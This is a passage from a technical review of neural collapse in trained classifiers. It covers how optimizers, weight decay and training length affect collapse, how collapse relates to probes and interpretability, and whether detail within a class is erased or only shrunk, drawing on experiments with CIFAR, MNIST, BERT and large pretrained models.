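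Distances within each class are better evidence that collapse is incomplete. The average squared distance between the representations of two images of the same class was 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.05 on CIFAR-100, where full collapse would give zero. With a loss function designed to produce collapse, these distances fell to 0.16 and 0.06. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 94.6% to 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.1% to 73.6% on CIFAR-100.

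They attribute the shortfall to a loophole in the usual objective. When weight decay applies only to the classifier, a network can halve the classifier's weights and double the representations. This lowers the penalty without changing any scores or making the classes more compact relative to the distances between them. The unconstrained features model prevents this by also penalising the length of the representations.

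### Training time and weight decay

Training accuracy is a poor measure of how far a network has collapsed. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that within-class variation is small in a network with a simplified feature-learning part when both the training loss and its gradient are small. Training accuracy can reach 100% well before either condition holds.

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, calculate how long the delay can be. They consider a fully connected network trained by gradient descent on squared error, with learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$. They prove that the training loss is below a small value $\epsilon_1$ after a number of steps of the order of

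$$\tau_{\text{fit}}\sim\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon_1},$$

while the within-class variance, measured relative to the length of the representations, is small after

$$\tau_{\text{collapse}}\sim\frac{1}{\lambda\eta}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon_2},$$

where $\epsilon_2$ sets how small. Apart from the logarithms, the second time is $1/\lambda$ times the first. With a weight decay of 0.0001, that is a factor of 10,000. These are times by which the theorem guarantees the result, so real networks may collapse sooner.

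Sakamoto and Sato saw the same pattern when they trained a small network on MNIST from unusually large starting weights. The network fitted the training images early, but its representations of each class contracted much later. Accuracy on new images rose at the same time as the contraction, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Stronger weight decay made both happen earlier.

*Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested these influences in more than 3,900 training runs, mostly with small convolutional networks trained from scratch. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, a network trained without weight decay reached an NC1 ratio of about 0.2 after 2,000 passes through the data. The best run with weight decay reached about 0.02 after 200 passes. Every network trained without weight decay classified all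 training images correctly by the fortieth pass, so the higher ratio wasn't because the network failed to fit the data.

Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, also increased collapse. Two runs that differed only in momentum ended with almost exactly the same training loss but clearly different geometry, so even the loss doesn't determine how collapsed a network is.

### The choice of optimizer

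Hill and colleagues finetuned with AdamW, a widely used optimizer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that AdamW does not produce full neural collapse. AdamW is a variant of Adam, which scales each weight's update according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. Adam adds the weight-decay term to the gradient before this scaling, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights directly.

In a simplex frame, the classifier's weight vectors sum to zero. For an image with representation $h$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $w_j$ is $(p_j-1)h$ for the correct class and $p_jh$ for any other. The predicted probabilities $p_j$ add up to 1, so these gradients add up to zero. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the gradients without scaling them individually, so the loss never changes the sum of the weight vectors, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero.

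Scaling the entries individually breaks this balance. Zhao and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which the optimizer keeps only the sign of each entry and the representations already form a simplex frame. With ten classes, each step moves one weight up and nine weights down by the same amount, so their sum falls by eight times that amount. In Adam's version, the decay term can eventually reverse some of the signs and stop the drift. In AdamW's version, the drift stops only when the separate decay balances it, which leaves the sum far from zero.

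This argument concerns the classifier's weights and says nothing about the spread within a class. The two can come apart, as the runs in which each optimizer came closest to NC3 show (lower values mean more collapse):

| Optimizer | NC1 ratio | Deviation from NC2 | Deviation from NC3 | Size of the summed weight vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.00002 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
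| AdamW | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 8.09 |

Of the three optimizers, AdamW produced the tightest classes but the worst alignment between the classifier and the class means. Zhao and colleagues call this combination partial neural collapse. Training with AdamW is therefore no reason to assume that detail within classes has survived.

The strength of the weight decay matters more here. At every step, AdamW shrinks each weight by the learning rate times the weight decay. The AdamW run in the table began with a learning rate of 0.005 and a weight decay of 5, so each weight initially shrank by 2.5% per step. Hill and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.0001, which shrink each weight by one part in a billion per step. On Waterbirds, 100 passes in batches of 32 take about 15,000 steps, over which weight decay would remove at most 0.0015% of a weight.

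Weight decay was thus practically off in those finetuning runs. In the unconstrained features model, only weight decay removes variation that the classifier ignores. Hill and colleagues' results are good evidence about a common finetuning recipe, but a recipe with higher learning rates, stronger decay and many more passes through the data could produce much more collapse in the same pretrained network.

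Developers have little reason to choose such a recipe for accuracy. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with mixtures of the two kinds of weight decay, keeping the total decay constant. Collapse grew stronger as the mixture moved from AdamW towards Adam, but validation accuracy hardly changed.

### Training examples and new examples

The theory describes training examples, but interpretability researchers usually study how a network represents new inputs. Hui and colleagues separate the two cases with three definitions. Let $h_S^t(x)$ be the representation of input $x$ after $t$ steps of training on a set $S$. Train collapse is NC1 in the limit $t \to \infty$, where $h_S^t(x)$ converges to $\mu_c$ for every training example $x$ in class $c$, and the $C$ points $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_C$ are distinct.

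Weak test collapse means that every new input ends up at one of the $C$ points, possibly the wrong one:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}h_S^t(x)\in\{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_C\}.$$

Strong test collapse means that every new input ends up at the right point, where $y^*(x)$ is the most probable class for $x$:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}h_S^t(x)=\mu_{y^*(x)}.$$

All three must hold for training sets of any size. Strong test collapse is therefore unattainable in practice, because a network trained on ten photographs would have to classify new ones as well as any classifier could. Weak test collapse is logically possible but would require a network to map a continuous range of inputs to a few points.

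Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks from scratch on five image collections. Each network trained for 80,000 steps, which brought the training loss close to zero. The variance ratio on test images stayed well above the ratio on training images and never became negligible. Some networks kept noticeable variation even on training images, such as those in CIFAR-10.

When Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the training images ended up more spread out around their class means and the test images less so. A second network showed the same pattern on Fashion-MNIST. The researchers stopped each run at the same very low training loss, and they expect that with unlimited training the spread of the training images would vanish regardless of how many there were.

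A bound from Sakamoto and Sato is consistent with the narrowing gap. Ignoring logarithmic terms and the network's complexity, the within-class variance on a class's $n_c$ training examples differs from that on new examples by at most order $1/\sqrt{n_c}$, so four times as many training examples would halve the bound.

Finetuning sets are often small, which is when collapse on training examples is the least reliable guide to collapse on new ones. A network finetuned on a few hundred images could pull all of them close to their class means and still spread new images widely. Hill and colleagues measured similar ratios on training and held-out examples because neither set had collapsed. The two ratios might diverge in a longer run, and the held-out ratio would then be the relevant one for a probe or sparse autoencoder applied to new inputs. Collapse on the training set still affects what a network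 learns, since it was associated with lower accuracy on a later task in the transfer experiments of Hui and colleagues.

### Collapse from layer to layer

Researchers also have to choose a layer, and the last one is usually the most collapsed. Hui and colleagues tracked all three hidden layers of a small network trained on 1,000 MNIST images. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most, the second later and less, and the first least. They call this cascading collapse and describe the result as preliminary, because they couldn't tell whether the earlier layers would collapse too or level off.

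*Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports the same gradient in networks trained with squared error. The NC1 ratio fell with depth, and it fell at every layer as training continued, dropping by two to three orders of magnitude in the final hidden layer. But the paper's topological measure of variability within classes rose over the same period, from 0.01–0.11 to 0.26–0.72. The rank correlation between the two measures was about −0.9 in three of four experiments and −0.21 in the fourth. The NC1 ratio can therefore fall without every kind of structure inside a class fading.

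Older evidence on finetuned models concerns how much each layer changes. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, compared BERT before and after finetuning and found that the top layers changed most. Learning to parse grammatical structure changed most of the model, while learning MultiNLI, one of the tasks Hill and colleagues used, appeared to make much shallower changes. Finetuning also had less effect on sentences unlike those in the finetuning data, and the model kept its general linguistic information.

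*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) found that finetuning changed BERT's attention, the mechanism that passes information between words, most in the last two layers for all but one of the tasks it examined. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) compared the spatial arrangement of representations before and after finetuning and found a correlation above 0.5 even in the higher layers, so much of the original arrangement remained.

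None of these BERT studies measured collapse. A layer can change a lot without its classes becoming tighter, and a modest change concentrated along a few class directions could lower the NC1 ratio sharply. But finetuning can't have collapsed a layer it barely changed. So someone who trains a sparse autoencoder on the middle layers of a finetuned BERT may be studying representations still close to the pretrained ones.

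He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Pre-Trained Model-Based Class-Incremental Learning through Neural Collapse*, adapted two pretrained vision transformers to a ten-class task by training small added components and keeping the original weights frozen. They tracked NC2 and report that the class means moved towards a simplex frame. When the models then learned further classes, the means of the earlier classes moved away from it. This shows that light finetuning can rearrange class means, but NC2 does not measure how widely each class is spread around its mean.

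### What to measure before calling a model collapsed

There is no agreed value of the NC1 ratio below which a network counts as collapsed. Measured values never reach zero, and Zhao and colleagues note that typical values differ between architectures and datasets. They compare each network's value with its value before training and with the lowest value in any of their runs. For a finetuned model, the natural baseline is the pretrained model, measured at the same layer on the same images and labels, because pretraining may already have produced fairly tight classes.

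The measurement should use the exact vector that the final classifier reads, on both training and held-out examples. If the ratio is close to zero only on training examples, the collapse is limited to the training set. Interpreting an earlier layer requires the ratio at that layer too. The geometry of the class means needs separate measurements, because AdamW can produce tight classes without aligning their means with the classifier, and class means can approach a simplex frame while the examples within each class remain spread out.

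Both versions of the variance ratio are also needed, because the trace form can get close to zero while much of the other variation within a class remains for a probe or a sparse autoencoder to find.

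## What tighter classes make easier to read

Tighter classes make a classifier's decisions easier to explain. A fully collapsed network predicts the class whose mean is closest to the image's representation, so the distances to the class means fully explain the prediction. For example, if a photograph's representation is 0.3 units from the goldfish mean and more than 1.2 units from every other mean, the network classifies the photograph as a goldfish.

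The distances also show how close the network came to a different answer. For two classes $c$ and $j$,

$$\|h-\mu_j\|^2-\|h-\mu_c\|^2=2\,(\mu_c-\mu_j)^\top\left(h-\frac{\mu_c+\mu_j}{2}\right).$$

The right-hand side is positive when $h$ is closer to $\mu_c$ and zero halfway between the two means. The choice between "goldfish" and "school bus" therefore depends on a single direction, from one mean to the other. A researcher who moves a representation along that direction can predict where the answer will change.

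Linear probes for the trained classes also need fewer labelled examples. The simplest probe estimates each class mean from labelled examples and assigns a new input to the class with the nearest mean. If the examples of a class lie at an average squared distance $s^2$ from their mean, estimating that mean from $n$ examples gives an average squared error of $s^2/n$. Halving $s$ therefore cuts the number of examples needed for the same precision to a quarter.

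Some evidence that label training favours this simple rule comes from Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*. They classified inputs by the dot product of the representation with each class mean, scaled to unit length, a close relative of the nearest-mean rule, and compared the accuracy with that of a trained linear classifier. For two image models trained on ImageNet's labels, the trained classifier was 0.1 percentage points less accurate in one case and 1.6 points more accurate in the other. For eleven models trained without labels, it was 2.8 to 10.0 points more accurate, or 5.8 on average. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so the labels may not be the only cause.

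### Collapse as a measure of interpretability

Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, go further and use neural collapse as a metric of interpretability. They studied three transformers for self-driving cars, which use map data and the recent paths of vehicles and pedestrians to predict where each will go next. The networks learn from recorded paths without class labels, so Taş and Wagner defined their own classes based on direction, speed, acceleration and type of road user. They then trained linear probes to recover these classes from the hidden states. The probes did not affect the networks' training.

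The probes were accurate on held-out data, and Taş and Wagner concluded that the networks had probably collapsed towards these classes. They also tested whether the networks use the information. They computed a single direction, called a control vector, from the differences between hidden states for slow and fast motion, and added multiples of it to the hidden states. The predicted speeds rose or fell accordingly. In another test, they roughly halved the future speeds in a set of recordings. Applying a control vector refined with a sparse autoencoder cut the average forecast error on these recordings by 64% without retraining. These results are stronger evidence than probe accuracy that the networks use the information.

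Of the two models compared, the one with the more accurate speed probe was also easier to control. Its probe was 94.5% accurate, and its predicted speed changed almost in proportion to the size of the control vector, with a straight line explaining 97% of the variation. In the other model, the probe was 75.3% accurate and a straight line explained only 28%. The models were trained on different datasets, so something other than readability could explain the difference.

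Probe accuracy is a poor measure of collapse, however. Full collapse onto distinct points guarantees an accurate probe, but a probe can also be accurate when the classes are spread widely, as long as a flat boundary separates them. Taş and Wagner also measured the variance within classes relative to the separation between class means. This ratio would be zero under full collapse, but it was 0.95 on one dataset and 2.46 on the other. These networks were far from collapsed, and their probe accuracy measured how easily the study's chosen labels could be read.

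*The Sign Code* (2026) reports the same combination in fully connected networks trained on photographs of house numbers. The NC1 ratio stayed above 1 at most widths and depths, but in networks that were wide and deep enough, the pattern of positive and negative activations still distinguished the classes.

Control vectors with different readable labels can also point in nearly the same direction. The vector for acceleration and the vector from "pedestrian" to "vehicle" were only 6.8 degrees apart, and the vectors for speed and acceleration were 11.5 degrees apart. Taş and Wagner expected this, since all three go with faster motion. But adding the acceleration vector is then almost the same as adding the vehicle vector, so neither name describes the direction well, though "more motion" might fit both.

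### Agreement between separately trained networks

Interpretability research would be easier if separately trained networks arrived at the same representation, because an interpretation of one would carry over to the others. Wang and Palmer (2023), in *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning*, report that collapse brings networks closer to this. They trained pairs of ResNet-50 networks with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the representations of images with the same label and pushes the others apart. Earlier theory predicts that two such networks should be linearly identifiable, meaning that one invertible matrix $M$ converts the representations of one network into those of the other for every image $x$:

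$$h(x)=M\,h'(x).$$

Wang and Palmer tested this with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in the two networks' spaces along which their representations correlate most strongly. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlations rose markedly only after collapse had set in, at about 98% training accuracy.

The part the networks shared was also compact. For CIFAR-10, a ten-dimensional summary built from the correlations between the two networks gave 93.8% test accuracy, compared with 95.9% for all 2,048 dimensions. For CIFAR-100, 100 dimensions gave 73.5%, compared with 75.9%. A researcher who only wants to know how the network separates the classes could therefore ignore most of the space while losing little accuracy.

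But once two networks have fully collapsed, linear agreement on the training images follows from the geometry. Suppose both networks place each class on a single point, and these points form a simplex frame. A rotation and a change of scale can map any simplex frame onto any other, matching each class with itself. Combined, they give a matrix $M$ that maps one network's representation of every training image onto the other's, because each image sits exactly on its class mean. This argument doesn't depend on what the images show, so two networks that had collapsed on the same meaningless labels would agree just as well.

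Networks can also make the same decisions without collapsing. Wang and Palmer report how many test images each network classified correctly and how many both did. The last column shows what the overlap would be if the two networks' errors were independent:

| Test images classified correctly | Network 1 | Network 2 | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 95.8% | 93% | 91.4% |
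| CIFAR-100 | 75.7% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 57.5% |
| ImageNet32 | 56.8% | 56.5% | 56.4% | 32.1% |

Wang and Palmer saw no collapse on ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with very small images. Yet the two networks' results were most similar on this dataset, where both classified almost the same images correctly.

### Labels with no meaning

To test what happens when labels are meaningless, Zhu and colleagues replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one, so a single class might contain frogs, ships and horses. They then trained fully connected networks and ResNet-18s of several widths on these labels.

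The networks that were wide enough memorised the whole training set. As they did so, their representations collapsed, with each class contracting and the class means approaching a simplex frame. Wider networks reached lower training error and collapsed further.

All the advantages of tight classes apply to the training images in this experiment. The nearest class mean explains each decision, and a linear probe can recover the labels perfectly. But the classes don't correspond to any concept, so tightness alone can't show that a concept is real.

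Hui and colleagues describe a way to produce collapse without further learning. Layers added to a finished classifier replace its last representation with a code for the predicted class, such as $(0,1,0)$ for the second of three classes. Every input, old or new, then maps to one of these codes. The classifier makes the same decisions as before, and the layers that distinguish goldfish from school buses haven't changed.

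Testing on new images reveals random labels, because nothing in a photograph predicts a label drawn at random. On new CIFAR-10 images, a network or probe would match such labels only about 10% of the time.

Earlier layers can also differ between networks trained on correct labels and those trained on partly random ones. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the first layer at which the nearest class mean gives the right label for almost every training image. They call this layer's position the effective depth. In a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, with 1% errors allowed, the effective depth was 5 with correct labels and 10 when 2% of the labels were random. On CIFAR-10, with 2% errors allowed, it rose from 5 to 6 when 10% or 25% of the labels were random.

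In the last layer, the nearest-mean rule worked with or without corrupted labels, although somewhat less well on CIFAR-10 when many were corrupted. Someone who checked only that layer could easily miss the corruption. Effective depth needs a baseline, though, because a hard task with correct labels may also need many layers. Galanti and colleagues also found that the nearest-mean rule in the middle layers tended to resist corrupted labels better than the network's own output did. When some labels are wrong, a less collapsed layer may represent the classes more accurately.

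These checks can detect labels unrelated to the images, but they can't establish that a class is a single concept. A network that has learned a merged class of deer and trucks, or that identifies waterbirds by the water behind them, can do well on new photographs of the same kind because the label is predictable from the image. Its representation may still group things that don't belong together.

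### Similarities between classes

Full collapse removes the similarities between classes that faithful concept structure requires. In a network that has not collapsed, some of these similarities can remain in the variation within each class. Avidan and colleagues studied this variation in 36 pretrained models for images, sound and text. They did not finetune the models, so their results describe the variation that finetuning could compress.

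An example of class $k$ has the representation $h=\mu_k+\delta$, where $\mu_k$ is the class mean and $\delta$ is the example's deviation from it. Avidan and colleagues found that these deviations have large components along the mean of their own class and along the means of a few other classes, which they call rivals. Deviations in random directions would have almost no component along any particular class mean, because the space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

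The rival classes are often related in meaning. In the largest DINOv3 model, an image model with about seven billion parameters trained without labels, representations of leopards vary towards those of snow leopards, jaguars and cheetahs, and representations of flutes vary towards those of panpipes and oboes. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Avidan and colleagues used short children's stories and treated the next word as the class. Representations of contexts that lead up to "cake" vary towards those for "delicious", "cookie" and "food".

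Other rivals tend to appear together, such as king crabs and plates. The evidence that rivals are related is mainly lists like these, and a few entries are harder to explain, such as "big" as a rival of "voice". But the competition is concentrated. In the DINOv3 model, a single rival out of 999 candidates is on average the strongest competitor for more than half of a class's images.

Avidan and colleagues then tested how this alignment affects accuracy. They gave each class its own random rotation $O_k$ and replaced $\mu_k+\delta$ with $\mu_k+O_k\delta$. This preserves the class means and all distances between examples of the same class, and changes only the directions of the deviations relative to the class means. On ImageNet, the accuracy of the class-mean rule rose from 85.5% to 100%. It rose to at least 99.9% in the 12 models for which they list results, which span all three kinds of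 data.

The rotation can't serve as a way of classifying new images, because it requires the correct class of each one in advance. Its value is in showing where the errors come from. Let $\hat\mu_k$ be the class mean scaled to unit length. The rule prefers a wrong class $j$ when

$$(\hat\mu_j-\hat\mu_k)^\top\delta \;>\; \|\mu_k\|\left(1-\hat\mu_j^\top\hat\mu_k\right).$$

The left-hand side measures how far this example's deviation favours the rival, and the right-hand side is the correct class's head start. A rough calculation from the model's average values puts the head start over a typical class's strongest rival at about 1.8 standard deviations of the left-hand side, so some images will exceed it. Randomly rotating the deviations in 4,096 dimensions typically leaves only about 1/64 of a deviation's length along any given direction. This raises the head start to about 25 standard deviations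 and eliminates nearly all errors.

The same variation carries meaning and causes errors because the score for a class is the component of the representation along that class's mean. If a photographed leopard looks somewhat like a jaguar and its representation records this as a component towards the jaguar mean, a researcher can read the resemblance there, but the jaguar score rises by the same amount. A large enough rise makes the prediction wrong. Similarly, the representation of a king crab photographed on a plate may have a component towards the "plate" mean. That component accurately describes the photograph, and it leads to an error only if "plate" scores highest, because the image is labelled "king crab".

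Rotating the deviations removes the errors but also makes the resemblances unreadable. In the Qwen3-32B classes that Avidan and colleagues examined, rotation shrank the components along the three most prominent class means to 11.3% of their former size on average, and those directions no longer carried semantic meaning. Anyone who knows the rotations can reverse them and recover the information, but until then it doesn't lie along directions that the class names describe.

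The rotation doesn't change any example's distance from its class mean, so the classes are no tighter than before, and the variance ratio that Hui and colleagues use stays the same. The class-mean rule can therefore reach perfect accuracy without the classes getting tighter.

Finetuning would remove this variation by shrinking it, an effect Avidan and colleagues did not test. In the unconstrained features model, the loss acts only along differences between the classifier's weight vectors. Under collapse, these line up with differences between class means, where the components towards rival classes lie. Training on labels may therefore shrink variation in how much leopards resemble jaguars sooner than variation in details the classifier ignores.

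### Better models without tighter classes

If tightness made a representation good, the best models should have the tightest classes. Avidan and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families. In the table, the class radius is the typical distance between an example and its class mean, divided by the length of that mean. The rival component is the fraction of the total spread that lies along the mean of the strongest rival class.

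| Model | Class radius | Rival component | Accuracy of the class-mean rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, 21 million parameters | 1.68 | 0.172 | 70.6% |
| DINOv3, 840 million | 1.29 | 0.164 | 85.5% |
| DINOv3, 7 billion | 1.50 | 0.120 | 85.5% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1.98 | 0.241 | 40.6% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 2.20 | 0.175 | 56.6% |

The largest DINOv3 model has wider classes than the 840-million-parameter one but is just as accurate. In the Qwen3 family, the largest model has the widest classes and the highest accuracy. The largest model in each family has the smallest rival component, meaning that less of its variation points towards the class most likely to cause an error.

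The direction of the variation also helps explain which classes are hard to classify. In the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model, 93% of classes vary more along the direction of their own mean than along that of any rival class. The rule is 87.4% accurate on those classes and 60.1% accurate on the other 7%. These comparisons rule out within-class variance as a general measure of a representation's quality. But they involve different pretrained models and different classes, so they aren't evidence of what happens when finetuning tightens the classes of one model.

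### Which sense of "interpretable" the evidence supports

The evidence supports the weakest of the three senses of "interpretable", which is that the labels are readable. Tight classes make the trained labels easy to recover and the decisions between them easy to explain, at least for inputs whose representations also fall near the class means. But labels can be just as readable without collapse, so a high probe score is not evidence that a network has collapsed.

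The evidence for nameable directions is partial. Anyone can use the labels of two tight classes to describe the direction that separates them, and the motion study shows that such directions can control a network's output. But the names come from labels a person has already chosen, and several names may fit nearly the same direction. Tight classes also don't supply names for the parts of an object. Jia and colleagues needed extra constraints to obtain separate directions within a class.

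This evidence does not support the claim that tighter classes represent the structure of concepts faithfully. Training on random labels also produces tight classes, and in pretrained models, some of the variation that tightening would remove reflects which concepts are similar to each other.

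## Whether detail inside a class is erased or only shrunk

When a class contracts, the differences among its members may disappear, or they may survive at a smaller scale. The within-class variance can't tell these outcomes apart. Suppose the class "dog" contains equal numbers of huskies and poodles, which differ along one axis of the representation. Huskies lie around $+d$ and poodles around $-d$, and each group scatters around its centre with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $s$. The variance of the class along this axis is $d^2+s^2$. The best probe for the breed puts its boundary at zero, and its accuracy is

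$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

| Network | $d$ | $s$ | Within-class variance | Accuracy of the breed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 98% |
| B | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.0125 | 57% |
| C | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.00000125 | 98% |

Networks A and B have equally tight classes, but a probe identifies the breed almost every time in A and does little better than guessing in B. Network C is network A with every distance inside the class divided by 100. Finetuning that turned A into C would only shrink the detail, while finetuning that turned A into B would erase most of it without making the class any tighter.

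A probe can still miss detail that has only shrunk. To separate the breeds' scores by the same amount, a probe needs a weight 100 times larger on network C than on A, and a penalty on the weights discourages this. Gradient descent also learns such a weight slowly. Both the gradient and the effect of a weight change on the score are proportional to $d$, so each step changes the score by an amount proportional to $d^2$. At the same learning rate, the probe learns about 10,000 times more slowly on C than on A. Researchers can avoid both problems by rescaling the representations within the class before training the probe.

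### Ten classes recovered from five labels

Yang and colleagues tested which outcome occurs in a real network by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five. They paired airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks, then trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it converged. The NC1 ratio for the merged classes fell towards zero and their means approached a simplex frame, so the network had collapsed by the usual measures.

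They then computed the average squared distance in the last layer between images from every pair of original classes, including each class paired with itself. At the end of training, images of the same original class were still clearly closer together than images of the two classes merged under one label. If the labels alone determined the representations, an airplane would be as close to a dog as to another airplane. Training for 1,000 passes through the data did not remove the difference. Airplanes also drew close to other airplanes first, and to dogs only later.

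In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues did the opposite, splitting each class at random into two for a total of 20 labels. Early in training, the representations formed ten clusters, one per original class. By the end, the two halves of each class had moved apart to match their labels, but they remained closer to each other than to other classes.

To measure how much detail survived in the merged classes, they tried to recover the original ten labels. They reduced the representations of each merged class to two dimensions with t-SNE and split the points into two clusters with a standard algorithm, without using the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the cluster from the full representation and tested it on new images. The classifier identified the original class of more than 93% of these images, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

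Because t-SNE stretches dense regions, it is a poor guide to how tight a class is, but here the stretching makes small differences easier to see. The original labels also provide a check that doesn't depend on how the plot looks. Yang and colleagues did use some outside information, since they told the algorithm to look for two clusters in each merged class and matched clusters to class names in whichever way gave the highest accuracy. But meaningless clusters would have scored little more than 50% even with the best matching.

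They also prove that such structure can form in a simple case. The inputs come from four clusters, two labelled $+1$ and two labelled $-1$, and a network with one hidden layer learns to predict the label by gradient descent. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from the same cluster and $x_3$ from the other cluster with the same label. After a certain number of steps, with high probability,

$$\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|\ll\|h(x_1)-h(x_3)\| .$$

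This happens because the hidden neurons align more with the centre of a cluster, which many examples share, than with the noise in any single example. The proof assumes conditions far from ordinary practice. With Yang and colleagues' example settings, inputs with a million dimensions would allow only about 83 training examples. The proof also covers only a limited number of training steps and uses a loss that resembles the usual one only while the network's outputs are small. It therefore explains how structure inside a class arises early in training, but not why it survives for 1,000 passes.

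### Similar subtypes blend together

Airplanes look nothing like dogs, so a network that puts both in one class probably needs separate features to recognise each. In practice, labels usually group similar things. Yang and colleagues tested labels of this kind with the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, each containing five related classes.

Here the detail survived only in part. t-SNE plots of the common vehicles superclass show bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among the invertebrates, crabs and lobsters mix, while the other three classes are separate. When Yang and colleagues instead merged the classes of CIFAR-100 at random, the classes inside each group separated much better. A probe trained on labelled examples might still separate bicycles from motorcycles, and even a network trained on all 100 labels may confuse them fairly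 often. But the pattern suggests that training on a label erases the finest distinctions first. A model finetuned on "dog" and "cat" could easily keep the difference between a dog on a sofa and a dog in the snow while losing the difference between two similar breeds.

Detail within a class often survives training, but whether it does also depends on the architecture. On the merged CIFAR-10 labels, ResNet and DenseNet kept the original classes apart, but VGG did not. The strength of the effect also varied with the learning rate and weight decay.

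### What full collapse would cost

Hui and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion by considering complete collapse. Suppose a network learns to sort the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two superclasses of five, and maps every new image to one of two points. Any classifier applied to these representations must assign the same class to every image at a point. It can correctly identify at most one class in each superclass, so its accuracy on the ten classes can't exceed 20%. In general, if $K$ labels cover $M$ equally common subclasses, the maximum accuracy is $K/M$.

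The same formula gives a ceiling of 50% for the experiment with five merged labels, where Yang and colleagues measured more than 93%. The result can exceed this ceiling because it applies only if new images collapse completely, and Hui and colleagues found no network in which they did. The 93% shows that the small remaining variation was enough to tell the subclasses apart.

Hui and colleagues also tested how collapse affects transfer to a new task. They trained a fully connected network to separate odd from even digits in MNIST, and a ResNet-18 to separate animals from objects in CIFAR-10. They saved copies of each network at different stages of training, gave each copy a new final classifier, and finetuned the whole network on the individual classes. In both cases, copies whose representations of the training images had collapsed further reached lower accuracy on the new task.

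These experiments don't show that the detail had vanished. Yang and colleagues read the detail from frozen representations, but Hui and colleagues retrained all the weights, so they measured how good a starting point each network was. A network may be a poor starting point even if the detail survives, because the relevant differences have become too small to learn from quickly. The more collapsed copies had usually trained for longer, and other effects of long training could account for part of the decline.

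The choice of classes may matter too. "Objects" covered airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks, which have more in common than airplanes and dogs do, and each label covered four classes instead of two. We would expect more blending under these conditions, based on the CIFAR-100 plots.

### Class collapse in contrastive learning

Supervised contrastive learning, the label-based grouping method that Wang and Palmer used, gives a more direct measure of how much detail survives. Its loss is lowest when each class sits on a single point, a state that researchers in this field call class collapse. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, trained networks in this way on coarse labels, froze them, and trained linear probes to identify the finer classes. They compared the results with those of networks trained by an unlabelled contrastive method, which pulls together only altered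 copies of the same image. The ceilings in the table follow from the formula $K/M$:

| Dataset | Coarse labels | Fine classes | Ceiling under full collapse | Probe, trained with coarse labels | Probe, trained without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | 20% | 51.8% | 77.6% |
| MNIST | 2 | 10 | 20% | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 100 | 20% | 56.1% | 60.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 67 | 200 | 33.5% | 43.9% | 44.9% |

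Training on coarse labels removed some detail on every dataset, but the probe's accuracy stayed well above the ceiling. The loss of detail was by far the largest on CIFAR-10, where the labels only distinguished animals from vehicles. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of labels, since two classes collapse more easily than 20. But MNIST also had just two labels, one for digits below five and one for the rest, and the probe still identified 95.4% of the digits. So the kind of images and classes must also matter.

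Chen and colleagues also show that spreading out a class is not enough to preserve its subclasses. The losses they studied depend on the set of positions that a class's examples occupy, but not on which example is in which position. If a husky and a poodle swap places, neither the loss nor the spread of the class changes. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore spread out the dogs without regard to breed.

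In one experiment, they added a term to the loss that pushes images of the same class apart, and trained networks with and without random alterations to the training images, such as cropping. The classes were spread out in both networks, but the probe for the finer classes was 35.4 percentage points less accurate on the network trained without the alterations. Their explanation is that a network that responds smoothly to altered images places similar images near one another, which keeps the members of a subclass together.

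In their theory, the error of a probe for subclasses grows with the ratio

$$\frac{\text{typical distance of examples from their subclass mean}}{\text{typical distance of examples from their class mean}} .$$

If we measure distance by standard deviation, this ratio is $s/\sqrt{d^2+s^2}$ for the huskies and poodles. It is about 0.45 in networks A and C and 0.98 in network B. Unlike the within-class variance, it doesn't change when the whole class shrinks, so it distinguishes erased detail from shrunken detail. But a researcher must already know the subclasses to compute it.

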